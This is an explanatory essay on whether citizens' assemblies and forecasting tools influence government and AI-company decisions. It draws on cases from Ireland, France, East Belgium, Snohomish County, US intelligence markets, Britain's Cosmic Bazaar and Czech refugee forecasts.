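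Weighting can't correct for traits nobody measured. The organisers suspect the technical subject put some people off. An assembly could match the population on age, sex and education and still have too few members who find AI boring or intimidating.

At the meetings, members question experts, discuss the evidence in small groups and draft recommendations. By the end of their second day, the Swiss members had identified eight groups of issues. They cut these to five on the third day and wrote their proposals on the fourth. Many assemblies then vote. An assembly on AI in Snohomish County, near Seattle, required 80% support. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that one recommendation, against using AI to replace entire departments, won 79%. With 29 members, that means it received 23 votes, one fewer than it needed.

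The Swiss assembly met on two weekends and the Snohomish assembly on three. Ireland's assembly spent five weekends on abortion over about five months, and the French climate convention met for seven long weekends over nine months. Preparation and the official reply took more months.

According to the Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann debate. Question 3* (2025), the Irish assembly of 2016 to 2018 cost €2.05 million, or about €21,000 per member, and considered abortion and four other subjects. A later assembly on drug use cost €1.64 million. The French convention had 150 members and cost about €5.4 million. These sums are small for a national government but would be significant for a town.

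### How many governments use them

The OECD's *Citizen participation and deliberation* counts 716 cases in 28 member countries between 1979 and 2023, with more than 80,000 participants. It includes only processes in which a public authority involved randomly selected people. The annual number peaked at 62 in 2021, an average of about two per country. Of the 148 cases from 2021 to 2023, 70% were local or regional and 41% concerned the environment.

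Other counts use different definitions. *2025 review* (2026), from the German website Bürgerrat, counts over 400 assemblies in Germany alone, with 58 launched or completed in 2025. In Germany too, the annual number has fallen from a peak of 76 in 2022.

Most assemblies disband after one report. The OECD's *Innovative public participation* finds that the number of permanent or regularly repeated assemblies, most of them local or regional, rose from 22 in 2020 to 41 in 2023. National governments have used assemblies often enough to know how to run them, but few consult one routinely.

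### Ireland and abortion

In 1983 Irish voters added an eighth amendment to the constitution, which gave a foetus the same right to life as the pregnant woman. Abortion was already a crime, and the amendment meant that parliament could not legalise it in most cases without another referendum. From November 2016 to April 2017, an assembly of 99 citizens and a judge considered whether to change the amendment. The members voted in favour of letting parliament decide the law on abortion, and 64% wanted abortion to be lawful whatever the reason.

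A parliamentary committee then spent several months studying the report. The committee recommended repealing the amendment and allowing abortion for any reason in the first 12 weeks of pregnancy. In May 2018, 66.4% of voters chose repeal, and parliament passed the new law that December, about two years after the assembly first discussed the subject.

A referendum would probably have come eventually without the assembly. Campaigners had been demanding one for years, especially since 2012, when Savita Halappanavar died after a hospital refused her an abortion during a miscarriage. The assembly had more effect on what the government proposed. Many politicians had expected to offer exceptions for rape and for foetuses that could not survive, but the assembly's vote was much more liberal. That gave the committee a reason to consider a broader law and gave cautious politicians some protection if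 they supported one.

The final law also required a three-day wait between a woman's first appointment and the abortion, which the assembly had not asked for. Louise O'Reilly, an opposition deputy who had sat on the committee, told parliament that neither the assembly nor the committee had recommended the wait, and that the governing party, Fine Gael, had inserted it (Oireachtas, 2026). She was speaking eight years after the referendum, in a debate on a bill to abolish the wait. The government had followed the assembly's general direction but kept control of the details.

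The outcome was different for a later Irish assembly, on gender equality, which recommended in 2021 changing what the constitution says about families and about women's duties in the home. The government wrote its own, weaker wording on care, and in March 2024 voters rejected two amendments, with 67.7% and 73.9% against. Voters might have accepted the assembly's version, but the result is a reason not to treat an assembly's approval as a forecast of the public's.

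### France and the 149 proposals

President Emmanuel Macron set up the French climate convention after the "yellow vest" protests, which began over a fuel tax. The 150 members had to find ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. Macron promised that their proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. In June 2020 the members presented 149 proposals, and Macron accepted all but three.

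People still disagree about how many of them France carried out. By the government's count, it had put more than 100 into effect at least in part. The environmental news site Reporterre judged in 2021 that only about 10% had survived unchanged and that the government had rejected more than half. The two counts differ mainly in how they treat proposals that the government weakened:

| What the convention proposed | What the government did |
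|---|---|
| End domestic flights where a train takes less than 4 hours | Ended them where a train takes less than 2.5 hours |
| Tax new cars that weigh more than 1,400 kg | Taxed those over 1,800 kg |
| Make thorough renovation of buildings compulsory by 2040 | Banned landlords, in stages, from letting the worst-insulated homes |
| Put climate protection in the constitution | Dropped the plan when the two houses of parliament disagreed on the wording |
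| Lower the motorway speed limit to 110 km/h | Refused |

The government carried out three of these five on a generous count and none on a strict one. Neither count gives extra weight to the proposals that would cut emissions most, so a government could carry out 100 small measures, skip the ten largest and report a success rate of over 90%.

Both counts also leave out what France would have done anyway. The rule on flights, which looks like a partial success for the convention, began as a condition of Air France's rescue during the pandemic. In spring 2020, before the convention reported, the government told the airline to give up routes where a train took less than two and a half hours. The final law extended this condition to other airlines. The car tax is better evidence of influence, because the finance minister had opposed the idea before accepting a weaker version.

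Macron's promise made the dispute worse because it suggested that the members were writing laws, although parliament and the ministries kept their usual powers. Ireland's members received no such promise and could see which body would consider their report next.

### A permanent assembly in East Belgium

In 2019 the parliament of Belgium's German-speaking community, a region of fewer than 80,000 people, created a permanent system of citizens' assemblies. A council of 24 residents, all of whom have served in an assembly, chooses the subjects and convenes a separate assembly, drawn by lot, for each one. The members present their recommendations to a parliamentary committee, which must respond in public, together with the responsible minister, and give reasons for anything it rejects. The two sides meet again about a year later to review progress.

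The arrangement removes two weaknesses of a one-off assembly. The government doesn't choose the subject, and it can't quietly shelve the report. It can still reject the recommendations, though, as Taiwan's agencies can when they answer petitions on Join. The first assembly considered the working conditions of care staff in 2020, when the pandemic had already put the subject on governments' agendas, so the region might have acted without the assembly.

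### Which recommendations governments accept

*What are the hard conversations happening around the world?* summarises an OECD finding that public authorities accepted at least half of an assembly's recommendations in around two out of three cases. The figure is less encouraging than it looks, because accepting a recommendation is easier than carrying it out and because it includes proposals that officials already favoured.

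*Cherry-picking Participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2018) examined why authorities adopt some proposals and not others. It followed 571 proposals from local participation exercises in Spain and recorded whether the authorities had adopted, altered or rejected each one. Few of the exercises resembled a full citizens' assembly. A statistical model separated the effects of a proposal's features from those of the exercise that produced it. Proposals from well-run exercises did better, but the features of the proposal itself mattered most. Authorities were more likely to carry out a proposal if it was cheap, had support within the municipality and did not challenge existing policy.

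A high acceptance rate may therefore indicate little influence, since a government might have adopted cheap proposals that fit existing policy even without an assembly. Assemblies do recommend measures that governments are not planning. Lage, Thema and colleagues (2023) compared the recommendations of European climate assemblies with national climate plans and found that measures to reduce consumption, such as fewer flights or smaller cars, made up three to six times as large a share of the recommendations as of the plans. A recommendation to delay a profitable AI model would be expensive and contrary to existing policy, so the Spanish results suggest that a government would be unlikely to accept it.

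### Assemblies on AI

Early assemblies on AI dealt with fairly modest questions. In 2019 the UK's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute, a research body, asked two citizens' juries (small assemblies) when people should get an explanation for a decision made by AI. The jurors put accuracy first in medicine, but cared more about explanations in recruitment and criminal justice. The regulator's 2020 guidance told organisations to fit their explanations to the setting. The juries plausibly influenced this guidance, although the regulator's experts might have reached the same view without them.

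Belgium convened a national panel while it held the presidency of the Council of the European Union. Sixty residents chosen by lot met on three weekends between February and April 2024 to advise on Europe's approach to AI. The European Parliament passed the EU's AI Act in March, before they had finished, so their advice could affect how governments applied the law or shaped later policy, but it could not change the law's text.

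The Swiss assembly of 2025 had no official sponsor, and no authority had promised to respond to it. Its 20 proposals included a new federal office for AI, a label for work made by people, a tax on providers whose AI permanently destroys jobs, and an independent body to audit compliance with ethical rules. The organisers describe the results as a basis for further discussion, and none of the proposals is known to have become law.

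The assembly also said little about the most extreme risks. In the survey of 734 people beforehand, 63% were very or extremely worried that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable, a larger share than for job losses. In their opening message, the members called for limits on AI's power to make decisions by itself, but none of their proposals would directly restrict the development of dangerous systems. They may have thought other subjects were more urgent, or may not have known what Switzerland could do about models built elsewhere.

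Snohomish County's assembly was much more closely connected to government. The county council supported it, and HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* reported that the council was expected to say which proposals it would carry out, and why. In spring 2026 the members approved 35 recommendations, including a rule that people always make the final decision and a board of experts, residents and staff to oversee the county's AI. The council recognised the assembly's work in July, as Richmond (2026) reported in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*. Council members had promised only to consider turning the recommendations into law.

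The Brussels region assigned the topic of digital technology to its existing citizens' climate assembly. *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles* (Hannaert, 2026) describes plans for about 65 residents to discuss it in autumn 2026, in the assembly's fourth round. Their recommendations go to the regional government.

Recommendations from people chosen by lot have rarely made it into a law on AI. The strongest example so far is Taiwan's 2024 assembly on scam advertisements. Parliament adopted its main proposals within months, though the ministry already wanted to act. Meta commissioned a deliberative poll on AI chatbots in 2023 with about 1,500 people in four countries, but was free to ignore the results. The principle on disability rights that Anthropic added to Claude's constitution came from online voting, not an assembly. No company is known to have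 withheld a model or delayed a training run because an assembly asked it to.

### Proposals for a global assembly

Advanced AI affects people in countries that have no say over the companies developing it, so some campaigners want a global citizens' assembly. Davies, in *OpenGovHub discussion*, lists five designs from a 2024 paper. One is a core assembly chosen by lot from many countries, with local assemblies that anyone can organise. A cheaper design would pay existing bodies to take up AI. For example, a standing climate assembly might consider the energy use of data centres. In July 2026 the campaign Citizens' Track on AI published recommendations for including citizens in the next United Nations dialogue on AI governance.

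Landemore and Audrey Tang have a more ambitious aim. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but any of them can catch a hare alone. Every hunter would rather have a share of the stag than a hare, but one who expects the others to leave the hunt will go after a hare.

Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each of two countries, racing is worth 6 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. If p is the probability that the rival will slow down, a country expects 10p from slowing down and 6 from racing, so it should slow down if p is above 60%. An assembly could help by moving each government's estimate of p from, say, 50% to 70%, even if it had no power to force either government to slow down.

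The argument assumes that racing is like hunting the hare in a stag hunt, a safe choice that yields less than cooperating. If a country could gain more by racing while its rival slowed down than by slowing down too, it would do better to race even if it fully trusted the rival, and reassurance would not help. Landemore and Tang think the stag hunt is the better description because a temporary lead might end in disaster for everyone, including the country in front. Many officials in Washington and Beijing may disagree.

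Even in a stag hunt, where each country would prefer to slow down if it trusted the other to do the same, an assembly would be weak evidence of what a government will do. It could show that ordinary Americans and Chinese both want a slowdown, but Chinese leaders do not need to win a free election and American leaders often ignore opinion polls. Inspectors who could see inside data centres would reassure a rival more. An assembly might be more useful earlier, by making it politically easier for a government to accept inspections.

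### The calls of 2025 and 2026

Ireland's parliamentary committee on AI called for a citizens' assembly in December 2025, as one of 85 recommendations in its first interim report (Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*), and again in a second report in June 2026. The committee's vice chair, James Geoghegan of Fine Gael, a governing party, supported the call in *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (Fine Gael, 2026). He argued that AI would affect every part of the economy and that earlier assemblies had generated "real momentum for action".

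The government appears not to have agreed. A week after the second report, the Taoiseach (prime minister), Micheál Martin, answered questions in parliament about AI and social media. He defended Ireland's practice of consulting children and young people and said "there is no reason we should not do it for AI", which is far from a promise to hold an assembly. In February the responsible minister had told parliament about plans for a summit on using AI for growth, with more than 1,000 business leaders, ministers, officials and academics.

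Even a government's firm promise to hold an assembly might not ensure that it takes place. The Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann debate. Questions 8–15* (2024) records that an earlier government had committed itself to four assemblies, on biodiversity, local government in Dublin, drug use and education. In September 2025, the Taoiseach listed the cost of every assembly since 2016, and the list included the first three but not the one on education.

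The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a call for a permanent national assembly on AI and society in the UK. The call came from a one-day event in spring 2026 with 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities, civil society and the wider public. Because this was a meeting of interested parties, the recommendation shows support among people already involved in the subject more than among the public. The UK government does not appear to have accepted the idea.

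### Who sets the question and picks the experts

Critics object that whoever organises an assembly can steer it. One way a government can do this is by refusing to hold an assembly on a particular subject. When the Irish government was asked for an assembly on Irish unity, it replied that none was planned (Oireachtas' *Citizens' Assembly* (2025)). An AI company or a ministry might likewise welcome an assembly on chatbots in schools but never hold one on the pace of AI development.

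The organisers can also keep members from straying beyond the question. In Snohomish County, Jessica Rhodes, a member who opposed AI, complained that facilitators had been "very dismissive" about the environmental effects of data centres. The organisers replied that they had to protect everyone's time and concentrate on what the county controls. Rhodes and a few others wrote their own environmental recommendations, and the facilitators eventually agreed to print them as an appendix. Other assemblies could offer this reasonable compromise from the start.

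Bias in the choice of experts is harder to detect. The main expert at the Swiss assembly, Marcel Salathé, works at the EPFL AI Center, which organised the assembly. On average, the members became more favourable towards AI, and one of their proposals was for lasting public funding for AI research, with EPFL named among the possible recipients. In the exit survey, they rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11.

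None of this shows that Salathé slanted the presentation, and Swiss citizens have good reasons to support public research. But high marks for neutrality are weak evidence that the presentation was balanced, because members who heard only one account of AI would have had trouble noticing what was missing. An outside panel whose members hold opposing views could approve the speakers and briefing materials in advance, as in deliberative polls. Snohomish County planned an independent evaluation, but that can find problems only after they have affected the vote.

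A permanent council like East Belgium's can raise a subject the government would rather avoid, but its members still need someone to tell them which experts to invite.

### Technical questions

A teacher and a retired engineer may not be able to learn enough about AI in three weekends to recommend rules for it. One reply is that elected politicians are mostly amateurs too, and may miss things that other residents notice. Jared Mead, a Snohomish County council member, told KNKX that some of the assembly's ideas would probably be unworkable, but that the council could not have thought of some of the others. But councillors have permanent staff who can warn them that an idea won't work.

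In the Snohomish assembly, one group wanted the county to stop using any AI system whose error rate exceeded 15%, while others preferred a limit of 5%. The right limit depends on how often people make mistakes at the same task. If county staff are wrong 10% of the time, a 15% limit would allow some systems that are worse than staff, and a 5% limit would ban some that are better. The limit should also depend on how serious the mistakes are, since sending an ambulance to the wrong street does more harm than misspelling a name.

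The members needed someone who knew these figures. The county executive had kept its staff away from the assembly to protect its independence, and several members complained that they could not question the people they were writing rules for. An assembly on a technical subject should reach its own conclusions but have full access to officials and engineers.

Lawyers helped the French convention turn its ideas into legal text. Technical staff could do the same kind of work for an AI assembly. If the members decided that a system must never be more dangerous than the people it replaces, engineers could work out how to test for that.

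### AI questions that suit an assembly

The OECD's *Taking action to achieve meaningful citizen participation* says public engagement matters most for decisions that are complex, value-based or irreversible, affect everyone and have long-term consequences. Many decisions about AI fit this description. An assembly could consider what level of risk is acceptable, who should pay when AI destroys jobs, and which public decisions a person must always make. It could also consider whether people would accept slower medical progress in return for more safety testing, provided that forecasters estimate the size of the delay and the improvement in safety.

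Diagnosing a dangerous model is still a job for specialists, and assemblies are unlikely to overcome a government's settled opposition. In the French case, proposals that required ministers to change course tended to be weakened or dropped.

Non-binding advice is most useful when a government is undecided, or when politicians privately favour a change but fear the voters. Both conditions applied to the Irish abortion assembly. A government that wanted similar results on AI could state in advance which decision was open, which parliamentary committee would receive the report and by what date ministers would reply. Making the advice binding would be simpler, but it would give lawmaking power to people whom voters had not elected and could not remove. For a question as large as a long pause in AI development, a referendum on the assembly's proposal would avoid that problem, at least within one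 country.

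## Forecasting inside governments and AI companies

The US intelligence agencies paid for the tournament that made superforecasters famous, and for ten years they ran a prediction market for their own staff. People who knew both projects say analysts hardly ever mentioned the results in finished reports. Britain and the Czech Republic have since tried other designs, and AI companies have begun to commission forecasts. No known public document shows that a forecast changed a major decision about AI.

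### The American prediction market

The market opened in 2010 on the agencies' classified network, and staff traded in points instead of money. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, report that about 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts, an average of 44 each. One of the officials they interviewed estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports cited the market, or one or two a year. None of the interviewees knew of any attempt to put the Good Judgment Project's poll results into a finished report, although the agencies circulated the project's training material among analysts.

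The market was popular as a contest, but few analysts used it for their work. It also had no permanent owner. The National Intelligence Council, which produces joint assessments for all the agencies, took it over, then returned it to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that a research agency shouldn't run a finished system, and the funding ran out in 2020.

*A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) lists 14 American government forecasting programmes since 1994. Counting the prediction market, 12 have ended. One, the Policy Analysis Market, closed in 2003, the year it opened, because of a controversy over letting people bet on national security. Most of the others were research projects that would have ended anyway, and several used statistics or machine learning instead of crowds. The recurring problem was that no agency took over the methods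 that worked. Ciocca and colleagues blame this partly on designers who had no particular user in mind, and partly on the gap between what research agencies will pay to develop and what other agencies consider ready to use.

The National Intelligence Council tried again in 2022 with a platform called INFER, which began with public questions on AI, quantum computing, biotechnology and climate change. Its public site later became the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Also in 2022, Ciocca and colleagues asked current and former officials how likely the US government was to adopt a crowd forecasting platform within five to ten years, and the average answer was 74%. This forecast will be hard to score because "adopt" could mean running a platform, which the government had already done in 2010, or having analysts routinely use the results, which has barely started.

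### What the officials blamed

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 people between June 2021 and May 2022 to find out why the agencies had made so little use of the forecasts. The interviewees ranged from regional analysts to ambassadors, and half had worked in government for at least 12 years. The researchers sorted their answers under five possible obstacles, and most answers fitted more than one:

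| Obstacle | Share of interviewees | Typical complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | No office was responsible, and analysts gained nothing by using the forecasts |
| Lack of interest | 56% | Decision-makers did not see what to do with a probability |
| Doubts about accuracy | 48% | Analysts and their readers did not know the platforms' record |
| Difficulty of use | 8% | Busy analysts had no time to experiment |
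| Lack of transparency | 8% | Readers distrusted an unfamiliar method |

Some interviewees thought that forecasting could damage an analyst's career. A scored forecast leaves a record of who was wrong, and a crowd forecast doesn't give a senior analyst's opinion extra weight because of rank. Others hadn't known that the market was any good, and one former analyst had assumed it was for "people who were bored".

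The percentages are imprecise because there were only 25 interviewees, and the top three obstacles are within three people of each other. The main question asked how to make new forecasting programmes permanent, not why the agencies had ignored the forecasts. This may have inflated the share for bureaucracy by inviting answers about offices and budgets. Because the researchers found most interviewees through earlier work on forecasting, the sample probably contains few people who think forecasting is a waste of time.

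Ciocca and colleagues also used 25 interviews, and some of the quotations match so closely that these were probably the same interviews. They report that most interviewees wanted explicit percentages rather than words like "likely", which can mean anything from 55% to 80% under the agencies' 2015 standards. It is odd that people who like numbers so often said that decision-makers have no use for them. The interviewees may be unusual, or they may want numbers about different questions. Samotin and colleagues cite experiments in which small differences in probability did affect national security professionals' decisions, so indifference to numbers can't be the whole explanation.

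The most popular remedy was a senior "champion", such as an under-secretary with a budget who insists on seeing the crowd's forecast. In Taiwan, vTaiwan's influence faded after it lost the minister who had pushed its proposals through, which supports the case for a champion. But a programme that depends on one person may not survive that person's departure.

A rule requiring analysts to mention any relevant crowd forecast and explain any disagreement with it might last longer. Sixty percent of interviewees supported such a rule. Taiwan and East Belgium similarly require officials to give reasons when they reject public proposals. Opponents feared that analysts would treat the rule as a formality. Even so, it would create a written record of every disagreement, which agencies could later use to check who had been right.

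### Britain's Cosmic Bazaar

The British government opened its own forecasting tournament, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020, run by the Cabinet Office unit that sets standards for intelligence assessment. Civil servants, diplomats, police officers and intelligence staff answered questions such as whether China would invade Taiwan by a certain date, using only public information. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) reports more than 10,000 forecasts in the first year, from 1,300 people in 41 departments and several allied countries. About 200 people took part regularly each month, and 30 to 40 questions were open at any time.

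By November 2021 the total had reached 19,000 forecasts, according to Ciocca and colleagues. Monthly forecasts had therefore risen by about half, from roughly 830 in the first year to 1,290. This is an impressive level of voluntary effort, since participants competed only for a place in the rankings.

Ciocca and colleagues present Cosmic Bazaar as a possible model for the United States, mainly because so many parts of government participated. But the American market had more than three times as many forecasters and still had almost no effect on intelligence reports. High participation can improve forecasts and help identify talented people, but there is no publicly known decision that Cosmic Bazaar changed, and its average Brier score is not public either.

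The restriction to public information lets departments and allies without access to secrets take part, but it also gives an analyst with a relevant secret report an easy excuse to ignore the crowd's forecasts. Of the 18 officials interviewed in the United States who gave an opinion on this, nine wanted only an unclassified platform, six wanted both kinds and three wanted only a classified one.

It is not publicly clear whether British officials still use Cosmic Bazaar in 2026. Other governments have tried similar tools. In HUMINT's *Foreign powers are using prediction markets to support their spies*, Adam Siegel, the chief executive of Cultivate Labs, discusses examples including Swedish help for Ukraine and Japanese forecasts about the politics of the Moon. His company wrote the software for the American market, so he knows the field well but has an interest in making it sound successful.

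### Czech ministries and the refugee forecast

Czech Priorities, a non-profit in Prague, worked much more closely with the people who might use its forecasts. For its FORPOL ("Forecasting for Policy") project, it approached government bodies where it already knew senior officials, and ran a tournament with Metaculus. The topics included the demand for teachers, personal insolvencies, the future of Czech industry and the supply of forensic experts. The project avoided foreign policy and intelligence.

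The staff first held several meetings with each partner to find out what it needed, then wrote two to four questions. About 100 forecasters discussed them for three weeks. The partner then received a report with the combined forecasts and the main reasons behind them, and met with the staff again to discuss how to use it. Sometimes the staff also drafted e-mails for officials to send to colleagues with the results.

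The organisers' best example of influence predates most of this work. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, widely quoted estimates were that tens of thousands of refugees would reach the Czech Republic by the end of the year. Czech Priorities used its forecasters' answers to build two scenarios, with 300,000 and 500,000 arrivals, and more than 430,000 people came. Czech Priorities and another research group used the scenarios in a study on how to integrate the refugees, and several ministries drew on the study when they designed support for housing, schooling and employment.

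This is better evidence than anything known from the American or British programmes, because it connects a forecast to particular policies. The forecast was also far more accurate than rival estimates. But the account comes from the organisers and does not cover what the ministries would have done without the study. Refugees were arriving every day, so officials would soon have noticed that the low estimates were wrong. The forecast may have given them a few weeks' head start, which matters a great deal for finding school places, but it may not have changed what they eventually did.

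Other partners often did less with their forecasts. If the topic was generally useful but did not feed into work already under way, the partner usually had too little reason to act. Czech Priorities warns that such forecasts can be worse than none, because an official who spends hours on questions and gets an answer with no practical use may avoid forecasting in future.

Weekly participation in the tournament also fell from about 160 people to 40 over six months. Forecasters preferred short questions with quick results, but the questions most likely to affect policy were often about narrow indicators that took a lot of research, and many would not resolve until long after the tournament ended.

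Czech Priorities decided to use short tournaments with attractive questions to identify good forecasters, and a standing group of more than 30 proven forecasters to answer officials' questions quickly. It also learned to offer other methods, such as scenario planning, because fewer policy questions than expected were suitable for forecasting.

### A bureaucratic problem or a poor product?

A veteran of the Good Judgment Project offers a different explanation in *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*. The essay cites the three main obstacles that Samotin and colleagues found, and argues that advocates of forecasting emphasise them because doing so absolves the advocates of blame. Many leaders are enthusiastic about forecasting, but the author nearly always advises them against holding a tournament.

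The main reason is that a good tournament question is rarely the question a leader cares about. Forecasters want something precise, such as whether North Korea will launch a missile that flies more than 900 miles by a given date. A leader wants to know how worried to be about North Korea and what to do. A tournament also can't reveal a danger that nobody has thought to ask about. Running one usually costs at least a six-figure sum, most employees don't enjoy taking part, and the organisation learns more about which employees forecast well than about the future.

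The author now works at the Swift Centre, which offers written briefings by proven forecasters as an alternative, and admits a stake in the argument. The cases still support much of the argument. One official whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed said that forecasting tools were designed to make analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". Another found the forecasts interesting but not immediately relevant. The researchers counted both remarks as evidence that decision-makers lacked interest, but the remarks could equally be complaints about the tools and forecasts themselves. The 56% figure for lack of interest therefore gives some support to both explanations.

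The Czech project is a better test because its partners had agreed to take part, staff had explained the method to them, and they had helped choose the topics. Many of them still did little with forecasts that did not fit into their current work. Poor fit with the decisions they were making is a more likely explanation than ignorance of forecasting.

Bureaucracy explains the American case better. Even if the questions had been perfectly chosen, some office would have had to get the answers into reports, and no agency wanted that job permanently. The essay's claim that few people enjoy forecasting also matters less in a large government, as the author concedes. The American market needed only a small fraction of the intelligence workforce, and 4,300 people took part.

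Some questions that can be scored are also useful to officials. Czech housing and education officials, for example, needed to know how many refugees would arrive. Nobody had to turn that forecast into advice, because a ministry that expects 400,000 people and has room for 50,000 can see the problem. Forecasts of quantities that officials already plan around, such as arrivals or hospital admissions, may have the best chance of influence. Most AI forecasts are about quantities that few ministries plan around, such as benchmark scores.

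*Forecasting in Policymaking* (Spokojny, 2022) describes four ways to tie forecasts more closely to decisions. Officials could simply have access to a wide range of forecasts, although they might pick only those that support what they already believe. Forecasters could monitor particular dangers, as existing warning systems do for mass killings. They could also estimate the chance of success for each option under discussion. Most ambitiously, officials could break every proposal into the factual claims it depends on and ask for a forecast of each.

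An AI company could try this last approach on a plan to release a model only to approved customers. The plan might depend on the claims that the approval process will stop most malicious users, that no rival will release an equally capable model within six months, and that better safeguards will be ready by then. A forecaster could put a probability on each claim. If the second looked unlikely, the company would know which part of its plan to reconsider, which it could not learn from a single forecast of "misuse".

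Spokojny thinks it would take too many resources and too much reorganisation for a government to do this for every decision. AI forecasters have since made forecasts cheap and quick to produce. But most of the effort in the Czech project went into meetings and choosing the questions, and officials would still have to attend the meetings.

### AI companies

A forecast about a new model can affect its release only if it reaches the people who approve releases. At Google DeepMind, a group called the Launch Review forum does this, according to Google's *AI responsibility update 2026* (2026). In 2024, the company published tests of its Gemini 1.0 models for dangerous capabilities, along with forecasts from an outside group, the Swift Centre, of when future models would reach certain scores on such tests.

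Those forecasts could help a company decide when stronger safeguards have to be ready, but they are little help in deciding whether to release the model it has just tested. Google DeepMind is not known to have changed a safeguard, a schedule or a release because of them.

Some of the rules that AI companies follow also call for forecasts. Under Anthropic's 2024 safety policy, staff were to make informal forecasts of how much a model's test results might improve with further training before the next full round of tests. Companies that sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk category than any they have now, and they may use combined forecasts and surveys to do so.

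These provisions could bring forecasts into decisions even if nobody campaigns for their use, because somebody has to produce the estimate. But a company can rely on its own staff, who may have no forecasting record and may be under pressure to name a late date. A regulator could ask outside forecasters for the same estimate, publish both, and score them once the date is known. The essay against internal tournaments still recommends them for situations like this, where people have strong reasons to mislead others or deceive themselves.

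### AI policy

Governments seem more comfortable with scenarios. In July 2026 the British Government Office for Science published five scenarios for AI in 2030, ranging from slower progress than expected to sudden acceleration. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) says the office wants officials to use the scenarios to explore plausible futures and test policies.

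A scenario without a probability can never be wrong, which may be part of why scenarios appeal to officials who fear being held to account. Scenarios can also be more useful than a number, because a department can check whether its plan would work in each one. However, an official given five scenarios that seem equally plausible can prepare for whichever costs least. The Czech refugee study avoided this problem by basing its two scenarios on a forecast. The British office could avoid it by asking human and AI forecasters how likely each of its scenarios is.

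The Swift Centre has tried to make AI forecasts quick for officials to use. It estimates that an official may have 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation. Its *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy* describes a competition in which it gave entrants forecasts for five AI scenarios, on subjects such as autonomous weapons and the effects on jobs, and a four-page template like those used for advice to ministers. This addresses the complaint that forecasts do not fit decisions, but it is not known whether any official has acted on one of the briefs.

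No government is publicly known to have based an AI policy decision on an AI forecaster in 2026. One reason not to hurry, given by the economist Harford (2026) in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, is that much of a forecast's value can come from the work of making it, just as students learn from drafting an essay and not from asking a chatbot for one. Harford also cites research by Tetlock and others in which taking part in forecasting tournaments tended to make people less politically polarised.

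If Harford is right, Cosmic Bazaar may have improved the judgment of hundreds of civil servants even if no minister ever saw a forecast. A department that replaced its forecasters with a program would lose that benefit. But this argument against using a program is weaker when the alternative is no forecast at all, as it usually is for an official with 48 hours to decide. That official could take a few minutes to write down a rough estimate and then compare it with the program's, which would preserve some of the thinking.

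Forecasts about AI sometimes reach very senior officials without any programme to deliver them. In May 2025 the US vice president, JD Vance, told a New York Times columnist that he had read the scenario *AI 2027*, but no decision is known to have depended on it.

### Why influence is so hard to prove

Citation counts can overstate or understate the influence of forecasts. An official who has already chosen a policy can quote the two forecasts out of forty that support it, even though they had no influence on the choice. An analyst might see a market price, soften a sentence in a report and never mention the market. One official interviewed by Samotin and colleagues said the American market's output was hard to cite under the agencies' rules for documenting sources. The estimate of 10 to 20 reports may therefore miss some use.

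Secrecy hides forecasting's successes as well as its failures. If a forecast once persuaded a president to cancel an operation, the public might not hear of it for decades. AI companies also keep their release discussions private. Secrecy is relatively less of a problem for the American evidence, because it comes from people who had worked inside the system and mostly wanted forecasting to succeed, so they had good reason to mention any major success, at least in general terms.

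Decision-makers could make influence much easier to prove by writing down beforehand what they would do without the forecast. Suppose an AI company thinks that delaying a release by a month would cost $20 million and would halve the chance of an accident that would do $1 billion of damage. If p is the chance of an accident without the delay, waiting is worthwhile when

0.5 × p × $1 billion > $20 million,

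which means when p is above 4%. Say the staff think the chance is 6% and plan to wait. Only a forecast below 4% would give them a reason to change the plan. With the 6%, the 4% and the plan on file before the forecast arrived, anyone who later read the file could see whether it had made a difference.

Companies and ministries may not want such a file to exist, because it would also show when they had ignored a warning. Some of the American officials said analysts were reluctant to make forecasts for much the same reason. A regulator could require companies to keep the file and let inspectors read it in confidence. Companies could then prove they had taken a forecast seriously without publishing their estimates of the risk of an accident.

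## How long the tools take and how long the decisions allow

A company that writes down its plan before seeing a forecast still needs the forecast before it acts. People making recent decisions about AI have had between six weeks and eight months. An AI forecast fits easily into that time, but most citizens' assemblies do not, and an institution may need years to get used to consulting either.

### How long an answer takes

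| Tool | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| AI forecast | FutureSearch on whether the rate of colds will halve | 5 minutes |
| Human forecasting team | Czech Priorities' forecasts for ministries | 3 weeks, plus meetings before and after |
| Online consultation | Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the surrounding county | About a month |
| Citizens' assembly | Two weekends in Switzerland, seven long weekends in France | 1 to 9 months, plus preparation and any official reply |
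| Adoption by an institution | US intelligence agencies' prediction market | Did not happen in 10 years |

The five minutes cover only the research. According to Astral Codex Ten, people who consult human superforecasters also spend time finding one, agreeing on exactly what the question means, and afterwards persuading colleagues to take the answer seriously. Scott Alexander thinks a well-known program would make the persuading easier, but somebody still has to decide what to ask.

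Suppose a ministry spends two weeks choosing its questions, three weeks waiting for human forecasters and two weeks discussing the results. An AI forecaster would cut the total from seven weeks to four, but making the AI ten times faster would then save only minutes.

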